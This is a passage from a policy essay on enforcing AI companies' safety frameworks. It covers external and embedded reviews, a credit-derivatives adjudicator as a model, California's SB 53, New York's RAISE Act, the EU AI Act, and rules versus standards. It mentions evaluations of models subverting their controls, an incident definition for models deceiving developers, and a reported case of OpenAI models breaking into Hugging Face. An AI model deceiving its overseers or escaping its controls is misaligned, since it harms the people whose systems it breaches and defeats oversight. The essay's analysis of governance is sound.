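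Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and they can publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

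The reviewers can't change the decision. After the chief executive and the officer approve the report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust. Within a week of that, it sends the report to the reviewers and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their objections will usually arrive after the decision unless Anthropic moves the review earlier, as it says it will try to do.

By late 2026, METR had published reviews of the automated research section in both the February and August Risk Reports. The two conditions did not require these reviews, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model in the reports crossed the threshold. METR assessed the evidence and the level of risk, which is close to judging whether Anthropic's finding was right, but it did not rule on whether Anthropic had kept its policy.

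The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, will be a harder case, because it is unclear whether Anthropic's November statement to investors about its overall progress makes any of its models "highly capable". Anthropic could say that it doesn't, and that external review is still optional, or it could treat the statement as enough. The Responsible Scaling Officer chooses between these readings, unless the Trust requests a review, which would make the question irrelevant.

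OpenAI makes fewer promises about outside review. It will work with third parties to test a model or its safeguards if it considers this warranted and suitable testing is available. OpenAI describes outside testing as a supplement to its own evaluations. For GPT-5, outside testers covered areas such as autonomy, deception and offensive hacking. The testers provide evidence about what a model can do, and OpenAI decides whether that evidence shows the model crossed a threshold.

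OpenAI can also limit what reviewers publish. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had estimated the dangers of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain. METR had recommended clear criteria for OpenAI's Preparedness thresholds, and its write-up discussed OpenAI's follow-up by comparing a draft with the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. METR did so and said its conclusions had not changed. The edit was small, but it removed evidence about whether OpenAI had made its criteria clearer, which outsiders need to know to judge whether it broke a commitment.

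Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that an independent party assess whether a company is following its framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that reviews could leak sensitive information, add costs and damage a company's reputation, and suggest borrowing solutions to these problems from other industries. They offer a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each design question, such as who conducts the review, what the reviewers see and what the reviewers publish.

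A compliance review would help most with promises that are already specific. When a promise contains the words "sufficiently minimize", the reviewer can accept the company's view of what is sufficient, which makes the review add little, or apply their own standard, which the company never agreed to. The review proposed by Homewood and colleagues would still show whether the company had skipped a required report, which the public often can't find out at present.

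### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with "employee-level" access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would take part in a pilot. The pilot's protocols cover matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

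The assessors will look at parts of OpenAI that outsiders rarely see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models, during training, testing and use inside the company, try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what the team was not allowed to check.

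The pilot has already led to an argument about whether OpenAI kept a promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet the pledge. He thought it plausible that the pilot met the White House Accord, a separate set of commitments that OpenAI cited in its announcement.

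Mowshowitz is right that what Apollo Research calls "scoped rules of access" is less than most people would understand by employee-level access. But employees of a large company don't all see the same things, and OpenAI can reply that it has only announced a first phase. Nobody is responsible for deciding between these answers. Even if the assessors described their access precisely, people would still have to decide what Altman's phrase had meant.

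Assessors could do more if companies gave them definite claims to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. If a company claimed that it monitored every training run in which a model could use tools, an assessor could look for a run it had missed. The approach depends on companies making falsifiable claims, and it covers only the commitments that rest on them.

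### An adjudicator chosen before the dispute

Participants in the market for credit default swaps choose an adjudicator in advance. These contracts work much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower has a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a forced restructuring of its debts. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, publishes standard definitions of these events, but they can't cover every way a borrower might get into trouble. Before 2009, the two parties to each contract had to agree between themselves whether a credit event had occurred, or go to court. Since then, the standard contract has bound both to the ruling of a regional Determinations Committee.

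At the time of the Greek debt crisis, a full committee had 15 voting members, ten from dealer banks and five from investment firms such as hedge funds. It needed 12 votes, or 80 percent, to rule that a credit event had or had not occurred, so the ten dealers couldn't decide without at least two investors. Any four members could prevent the committee from ruling, but the question would then go to a panel of three outside experts.

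In early 2012, Greece was preparing to exchange its privately held bonds for new ones worth much less. On 1 March, the committee for Europe considered whether special treatment for the European Central Bank had pushed other bondholders down the queue for repayment, and whether Greece had made a deal with private bondholders that amounted to a restructuring. It ruled unanimously that there had been no credit event. On 9 March, after Greece decided to force the exchange on investors who had refused it, the committee ruled unanimously that a restructuring had occurred. Greece had already exchanged most of the old bonds by 19 March, when an auction set a price of 21.5 percent of face value, which mainly reflected the value of the new bonds. Sellers of protection had to pay the other 78.5 percent, or roughly $2.5 billion on about $3.2 billion of net protection.

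In its first ruling, the committee had to decide whether a defined event had happened yet, and the definition did not cover expected losses. The ruling looked absurd to some investors because it was widely known by 1 March that bondholders were about to lose most of their money. Eight days later, after Greece had acted, the committee applied the same definition to the new facts.

Critics object that the committee's members trade the contracts on which they rule, so a bank could vote for whichever answer pays it more. The usual defence is that members have opposing interests, rulings need a large majority, the committee publishes each member's vote, and every member would lose business if investors stopped trusting the contracts. Dealers also buy and sell protection on the same borrower, so many of them have less at stake than their total trading suggests. This defence is reasonable but incomplete,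 because the voting rule would not protect everyone else if enough members held the same position, and the published votes don't show what each member stood to gain.

Even so, this conflict of interest is milder than the one in AI safety frameworks. An AI company usually decides whether it has kept its own promises, whereas Greece had no vote on whether it had restructured its debt. A committee of rival developers, evaluators and independent experts would have conflicts too. Rivals might want to find a competitor in breach, but they would also know that the same reading could bind them later.

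Such a committee would find it harder to establish the facts than ISDA's did. Greece passed its law and announced the forced exchange in public, so the ISDA committee could rule on the same day. Evidence about an AI model's capabilities and safeguards is mostly inside the company, so a committee would need investigators with at least the access that OpenAI has given its assessors. It would also need definitions as detailed as ISDA's, because 15 people voting on whether a risk was "sufficiently" small would mostly be voting on how much risk they would accept.

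## What the laws fix and what they leave open

AI companies have no equivalent of the ISDA committee, but some outsiders can now seek or impose fines on them. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York's attorney general will have the same power from 1 January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. All three regimes set precise numbers for who must comply, how quickly a company must report an incident and how large a fine can be, but they mostly let the companies decide how dangerous a model may be.

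### Where the laws use numbers

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original text with one that closely follows California's law.

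The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, the developer must then assess and mitigate that risk, ensure "adequate" cybersecurity and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Because these requirements are so open to interpretation, the Act lets companies rely on a voluntary code to show that they comply. This *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is much more detailed than the Act, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

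| Provision | Type | California | New York (from 2027) | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rule | More than 10^26 operations | Same | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Revenue | Rule | More than $500 million a year | Same | No cut-off |
| Scale of harm | Number inside a standard | A "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | No figure |
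| Incident reports | Rule, but a standard may decide when the clock starts | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or grounds for "reasonable belief" | 2 to 15 days after awareness, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | Rule | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Changes to a framework | Rule, but in the two states only for "material" changes | Publication within 30 days | Same | Unredacted text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
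| Content of a framework | Standard | How the company "approaches" ten topics | How it handles them "in detail" | "State-of-the-art", with measurable risk tiers |
| Safeguards | Standard | Whatever the company's framework promises | Same | "Appropriate" |
| Permitted risk | Left to the company | Not stated | Not stated | What the company justifies as "acceptable" |

A cut-off for computing power is easy to apply but goes out of date. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the EU chapter's drafting said they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. The threshold of 10^25 operations covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

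From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These would be good tests for any breach criterion, but California applies them only to defining who has to comply.

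The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is imprecise in practice because companies have to apply it before anything has happened. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale. Two people who agree on the figure could still disagree about whether a one in 10,000 chance of reaching it is material.

Even a reporting deadline depends on when the reporting period starts. Suppose a company's staff learn facts on 3 March that make them strongly suspect a critical safety incident has occurred, and they confirm it on 20 March. In New York, the company would have to report by 6 March if those facts established a "reasonable belief". In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April. Both states also require a company to notify an appropriate authority within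 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A company also has to decide whether an event counts as an incident. California recognises four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". There were no reported injuries when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the breach would probably count only under the fourth definition, and only if the models had deceived OpenAI and not simply escaped.

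The EU Code fits that event better, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. His complaint suggests that a deadline is of limited use when the company decides whether there is anything to report.

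### Material, reasonable, appropriate and acceptable

Much of what the three regimes leave open depends on the meaning of four words. One is "material". In California and New York, a company has to publish a changed framework and justify the change only if it is "material", and the company is the first to judge this. In May 2025, before SB 53 existed, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard and described the change as a minor revision. A company that took the same view of a similar change today might conclude that it did not have to justify the change.

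California and New York use "reasonable" in almost the same sentence but let different people decide what it means. Both states require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". In California, the developer chooses the other schedule and notifies the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it. A developer that preferred to report once a year could therefore adopt that schedule in California by giving notice, though someone might object later.

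Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They define best practice as what developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best method at the time. A regulator can therefore compare one company's safeguards with those of its rivals, though the comparison would be less useful if the whole industry were careless.

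"Acceptable" is the most important of the four words, and the Code has companies define it themselves. For each main risk, a company must define "measurable" tiers of model capability, with at least one beyond the current model's abilities. The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds an "appropriate" safety margin for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that fail.

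Unlike either state law, the Code also contains something close to a duty to halt. A company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If a company judged the risks unacceptable and released the model anyway, the Commission would have a simple case. If the company had set a lenient criterion and met it, the Commission would have to argue that the criterion was inadequate.

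Another provision would help with such an argument. A company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety "would no longer hold" in its report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. Suppose a company relies on filters that block requests for help with weapons, and lists a reliable public jailbreak as one such condition. If somebody then publishes one, the AI Office can cite that list, and the company has to update its report "within a reasonable amount of time". The public might not be able to cite the list, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks.

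The company must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The rule is clear, but five samples provide only a weak check. If a fault in the test affected one sample in ten, five samples would miss it about 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). The low minimum matters less because the AI Office can ask for more.

### How California enforces a company's own framework

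SB 53 sets no safety level of its own. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including its capability thresholds, mitigations, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under the framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. If it violates the framework or one of the other duties, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

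In California, a company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it could comply with a framework that had very high thresholds or hardly any numbers. In New York, it must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. A single paragraph on thresholds might therefore be enough in California but not in New York, although someone would have to decide how much detail is enough.

Some of SB 53's definitions settle matters that companies left open. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a covered company now repeated Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in California, its risk summary would be late, because the summary is due by the day of deployment. It would be hard to believe a claim that the company was evaluating the model by gathering feedback,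 since the model was open to everyone.

SB 53 also has a narrow good-faith exception. The ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", but the exception covers only statements. Suppose a company interprets an ambiguous clause in its framework in good faith as not requiring a safeguard, skips the safeguard and announces that it has complied. If that interpretation was reasonable, the announcement is not a violation, even if the interpretation was wrong. Skipping the safeguard is still a violation unless the company can show that its interpretation was correct. OpenAI's claim in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that its wording was ambiguous would therefore help it more against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of non-compliance.

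A California State Assembly analysis lists the addition of this exception among the final changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and made companies' assessments of internal risk confidential.

The provision on amendments gives companies more freedom. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need approval or advance notice. Suppose a company weakens a safeguard on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March that meets only the new version, and publishes that version on 31 March. On 10 March, the public could read only the old version, and SB 53 doesn't specify which one the company had to follow. The attorney general could argue that the published version was binding, and the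 company could reply that the 30 days would then serve little purpose. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, requiring publication by the day a change takes effect.

A company can satisfy the duty to publish with either a vague framework or a precise one, but a precise one gives the attorney general far more to enforce. Suppose a company makes 20 precise promises and has a 5 percent chance of missing each one in a given year. If the misses are independent, its chance of breaking at least one that year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If it replaced all 20 with a promise to take "appropriate" steps, it could behave the same way without clearly breaking its promise. It could also delete any promise that goes beyond what the law requires.

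The size of the fine weakens this incentive. The maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue, so the fine gives a company little reason to rewrite its framework, but also little reason to keep an expensive promise. The total could be larger if violations add up, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. A company that used a model internally for 60 days without a promised safeguard could be fined up to $1 million if this counted as one violation, or up to $60 million if each day counted separately. Many companies would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the penalty.

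Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general that the company has violated the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Like the companies' own reporting channels, these protections help most in enforcing a framework that is precise enough for an employee to recognise a violation.

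### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. This changes which of OpenAI's promises the law most clearly enforces. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI now has two documents that cover many of the same dangers.

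| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Highest level in cybersecurity | Critical | Tier 3, with essentially the same definition |
| Response at that level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No response specific to the tier |
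| Test for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", or further measures "sufficiently minimize" it |
| Models before release | Covers development | Covers internal deployment "in some cases" |

The new document covers smaller disasters than the old one, and is stricter in that respect, because OpenAI took the figures from California's law. However, it mentions only deaths, while the law also covers serious injuries.

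The cyber tiers resemble the old levels. A Tier 2 model, roughly equivalent to High, gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI calls its thresholds measurable but gives no scores for them, and it decides whether a model has crossed one in the same way as before.

The larger difference is in what OpenAI must do once a model reaches a tier. In the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity leads to a list of safeguards, including the one at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. In the new document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, which it tailors to the model "as appropriate". Proving that a model had reached Tier 3 therefore wouldn't show that OpenAI owed any particular safeguard. Critics would also have to prove that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI doesn't define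 an acceptable level.

Under the Code, a company's full framework must include at least a high-level description of the mitigations it would need at each tier. The Code also requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in elections. OpenAI's public document has neither, and describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory". The missing parts may be in the version that OpenAI gives the AI Office, since the public document is only a summary for EU purposes. For California, however, the public document is the framework itself.

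If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt, it could argue that it had not violated SB 53's duty to comply. SB 53 requires "a" framework, and OpenAI has published a separate document for that purpose. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and that the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. The attorney general could also point out that OpenAI has written that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and that it refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. A court could reasonably accept either side's argument.

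The attorney general could also reply that OpenAI had misled the public. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including statements made outside the legal framework. If OpenAI announced that it follows the Preparedness Framework while ignoring part of it, the announcement could be a violation. OpenAI could then use the good-faith exception, which would not have helped it against a charge of non-compliance. Separating the documents therefore makes the older promises harder to enforce, although the law still partly covers them.

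OpenAI has a fair argument for separating its voluntary promises from its legal obligations. If every voluntary promise became legally binding, a company would have a strong reason to withdraw the ambitious ones. With two documents, it can keep experimenting in one while the other is legally enforceable. Whether this works depends on how much the legal document requires, and OpenAI's requires little that an outsider could check. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex is a separate matter because it concerns a February release, before the new document existed.

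Anthropic had already separated its documents in a similar way. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond legal requirements. When it removed its pause commitment from that policy two months later, it was by its own account not changing the document that California enforces. The attorney general could again argue that SB 53 defines a framework by its content. But at both companies, the commitments that outsiders have argued about most now appear in the documents that the companies treat as voluntary.

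### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The EU has the strongest powers. Its obligations on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

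The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted "intentionally or negligently", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that studied a hard question carefully and got it wrong might therefore infringe the Act without paying a fine. SB 53 has no such condition for penalizing a company that breaks its framework, though the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

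Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A request for information falls well short of a finding of breach, but it creates a duty that is easy to judge, since a company can be fined for not answering or for giving misleading answers.

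Judging whether a risk was acceptable will take much more work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. In 2025, the Code's chairs had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of those models.

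Enforcement in California is harder to follow from outside, as the attorney general's silence about GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Under SB 53, the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports, internal risk assessments or reports from covered employees. From January 2027, officials must publish annual reports on incidents and on what employees have reported, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. These annual reports could show how many incidents the state had reviewed without showing which companies were involved or whether they had broken their frameworks.

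OpenAI's August 2026 proposal would add a duty that applies whatever a company chooses to promise. Developers would have to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to the company's wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This describes the Hugging Face breach much better than SB 53's current definitions do. Compliance would also be fairly easy to judge, because an investigator could look for training runs that nobody had monitored. OpenAI's other request, for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, would need more detail before anyone could say what violates it.

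The proposal might also help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, but that the protections might still be necessary. SB 53's revenue cut-off would exempt the smallest companies if legislators applied it to the new duty, but some of the law's current duties apply to every developer of a frontier model.

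In New York, the office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make the RAISE Act more precise by adopting regulations, without going back to the legislature. It could, for instance, try to define a "material" change. It can also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. Large developers will fund the office through an assessment, and it can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement. The power to fine a company for breaking its own framework stays with the courts and the attorney general.

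Congress could change what California requires of AI companies, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. A federal act could replace a company's duty to follow its own framework with a firmer test, or remove the duty without replacing it. SB 53 already lets a company choose to follow federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated those rules as at least roughly as strict. A company that makes this choice and then breaks the federal rules violates California law.

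## What legal experience shows about rules and standards

Legislators in California, New York and the EU set specific deadlines and fines, but used words like "appropriate" for the harder questions. Many fields of law combine precise rules and open-ended standards in this way, and legal scholars have tried to explain when it makes sense. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as a matter of cost. A rule usually costs more to write because its drafters must settle its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for an adjudicator judging what they did.

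### When a rule is worth its cost

Suppose a rule costs $100 to write and $2 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $20 to write and $12 each time someone applies it. After *n* applications, the rule has cost 100 + 2*n* dollars and the standard 20 + 12*n*, so the two break even at 8 applications.

| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 32 |
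| 3 | 106 | 56 |
| 8 | 116 | 116 |
| 40 | 180 | 500 |

A speed limit is well worth the work of writing it because drivers and police apply it millions of times. Rules suit frontier models less well because companies release few of them and each differs from the last. Anthropic set cut-offs for its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.5, but three months later it surveyed staff about the next model without setting any. At the invented prices, a rule used once costs 102, more than three times as much as a standard.

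A rule can also become obsolete. If new models saturate a test so quickly that somebody has to write a new rule after every five applications, each application costs 22 on average, and the rule's total cost always stays above the standard's. In the long run, each version has to last about ten applications to be worth writing.

Companies could spread the cost of writing a rule by sharing it. If ten companies each write their own rule and apply it four times, they spend 1,080 in total, compared with 680 for ten separate standards. If they all share one rule, they spend 180, compared with 500 for one shared standard. A regulator or industry body may therefore find it worthwhile to write a rule that no single company would write for itself.

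Some questions recur in the same form with every release. One is whether the company published its test results by the day the public got access, and the answer doesn't depend on what the model can do. Rules suit questions like this even when models change quickly.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. An engineer who wants to start a training run can check whether a specific required test has been done. If the policy instead requires "appropriate" testing, the engineer has to predict what an adjudicator will later accept, and may settle for a convenient guess.

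### When the company applies the standard to itself

These sums assume an adjudicator with no stake in the answer. A company judging itself may spend the same 12 on each decision but decide less reliably. Suppose it wrongly clears itself in one case in ten, and each wrong clearance exposes other people to harm worth 200. This adds an average of 20 to the cost of each application, raising the cost of the standard to 32 each time. The rule then becomes cheaper from the third application instead of the ninth.

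The company doesn't pay the extra 20, though. If it counts only its own costs, it still breaks even at 8 applications. But if it can clear itself quickly, at a cost of 3 per decision, it would have to apply the rule more than 80 times before preferring it to the standard. A company may therefore choose vague wording because it costs the company less, even when precise wording would cost less for everyone combined.

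The comparison is too favourable to rules in one way, because it leaves out their mistakes. A fixed test may miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones, and companies may learn to get around it. Keeping the standard but appointing an independent adjudicator could be better than replacing the standard with a rule. This would bring the cost of each application back towards 12 without anyone having to write a rule, which helps most where nobody yet knows what the rule should be.

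### Why some judgement always remains

Even a carefully drafted rule leaves some cases to decide. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argues that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, in which someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

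Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell into the penumbra of "deployment", where it is unclear whether the word applies. Free public access to an "experimental" model has something in common with selling a finished model to everyone, which is deployment, and with running a model only on a company's own test computers, which is not.

Better drafting can shrink the penumbra. SB 53's definition of deployment would settle most of Google's case, but someone would still have to decide whether the main purpose of the access was to develop or evaluate the model. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that lawyers' rules for interpreting unclear words can't fully solve this problem, because those rules also consist of general words that need interpreting.

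He thought the difficulty would remain even in a more exact language, because people can't foresee every combination of facts. Until an unforeseen case arises, they also haven't fully decided what they want. Legislators who ban cars from a park have decided that quiet matters more than driving, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When OpenAI promised to halt "further development" of a Critical model, it likewise left open whether it would give up smaller training runs under tighter security, a choice it had to make when Astra arrived.

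Hart argued that giving a word in a rule one fixed meaning, whatever the circumstances, settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark", and forces people to apply the rule even when doing so defeats their own aims.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart was too confident even about the core. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller asked about patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, but the usual reasons for keeping vehicles out of a park hardly apply to one that never moves. A commitment to halt development, read literally, could likewise forbid staff from running the model to test its safeguards.

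An adjudicator who considers a rule's purpose can avoid such results, but can also excuse conduct that the rule's words were meant to forbid. This is especially worrying when the adjudicator is the company itself, because it can usually find some purpose that its conduct served.

Even so, rules work well when, as Hart observed, one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else about it. Legislators can forbid killing and list a few exceptions, such as self-defence, because so little else could justify it. A comparable rule for AI might forbid releasing a new frontier model to the public if nobody has tested it for dangerous capabilities. Rules also work well when people mainly need a settled answer, such as which side of the road to drive on. Whether a company has 14 or 15 days to report an incident matters much less than whether everyone knows the deadline.

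### How courts judge a breach of contract

Contract law relies heavily on judgement after the event. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, a 1921 New York case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, a builder had built a country house at a cost of more than $77,000. The contract required pipe made in Reading, but a subcontractor had carelessly installed some pipe from other factories. By the time the owner found out, most of the pipe was inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing parts of the house. The builder refused to replace it and sued for the last $3,483.46 of the price.

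The court ruled for the builder, with three judges dissenting. Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that the builder had not done everything it promised. But he held that when an omission is "both trivial and innocent", the owner may have to accept compensation for any loss and still pay for the house. He said courts should consider the purpose of the term, the builder's excuse and the cruelty of enforcing the exact wording. He did not extend this leniency to anyone who broke a term wilfully.

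In such cases, courts ask whether the breach is material. If it is, the other party may stop performing its side of the contract. Otherwise the contract continues, but the other party can still claim damages. Section 241 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law that courts often follow, lists five circumstances to consider. The table applies them to the three-day delay in testing that Anthropic reported in 2024.

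| Circumstance | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses | Very little, unless a model became dangerous in those three days |
| How well compensation could make up for the loss | Hard to say, because nobody had a claim to compensation |
| How much the party that failed would forfeit | A great deal if the penalty were withdrawing a model, nothing if there were no penalty |
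| How likely that party is to correct the failure | It had already finished the tests |
| Whether that party acted in good faith | It disclosed the delay itself |

On this test, the delay was a breach but probably not a material one. The weak testing methods Anthropic reported at the same time look more serious, because a weak test may not give the warning people wanted from it. AI companies and their critics usually argue about whether there was any breach. If commitments distinguished minor breaches from material ones, companies could admit small failures more easily, and critics could focus on failures that defeat a commitment's purpose.

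The Restatement calls materiality a "necessarily imprecise and flexible" standard, but court procedure and shared conventions limit how judges apply it. Each side can present evidence and challenge the other's, and a higher court can reverse the decision. When wording is unclear, judges give great weight to the parties' purpose, and if two meanings are both reasonable, they generally prefer the one less favorable to whoever wrote the text.

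In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, these conventions would have supported different readings. OpenAI's reading fitted the purpose of its table of safeguards, but the fact that OpenAI had written the table would have counted against it. A court could have decided either way, but it would have had to explain its decision, and other companies could have used that explanation when they wrote or interpreted similar clauses.

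Published decisions make a standard cheaper to apply over time. The standard in the earlier example costs 20 to write and 12 to apply. If each ruling makes the next application cheaper by 1 until the cost reaches 2, the first eleven applications cost 77, for a total of 97 including the writing. A rule would have cost 122 by then, and since each further application costs 2 under either, the standard would remain cheaper overall. Hart compared a line of rulings on reasonable care to the work of an official body that writes detailed rules. Without published rulings, people have to argue about what counts as "sufficient" safeguards almost from the beginning each time.

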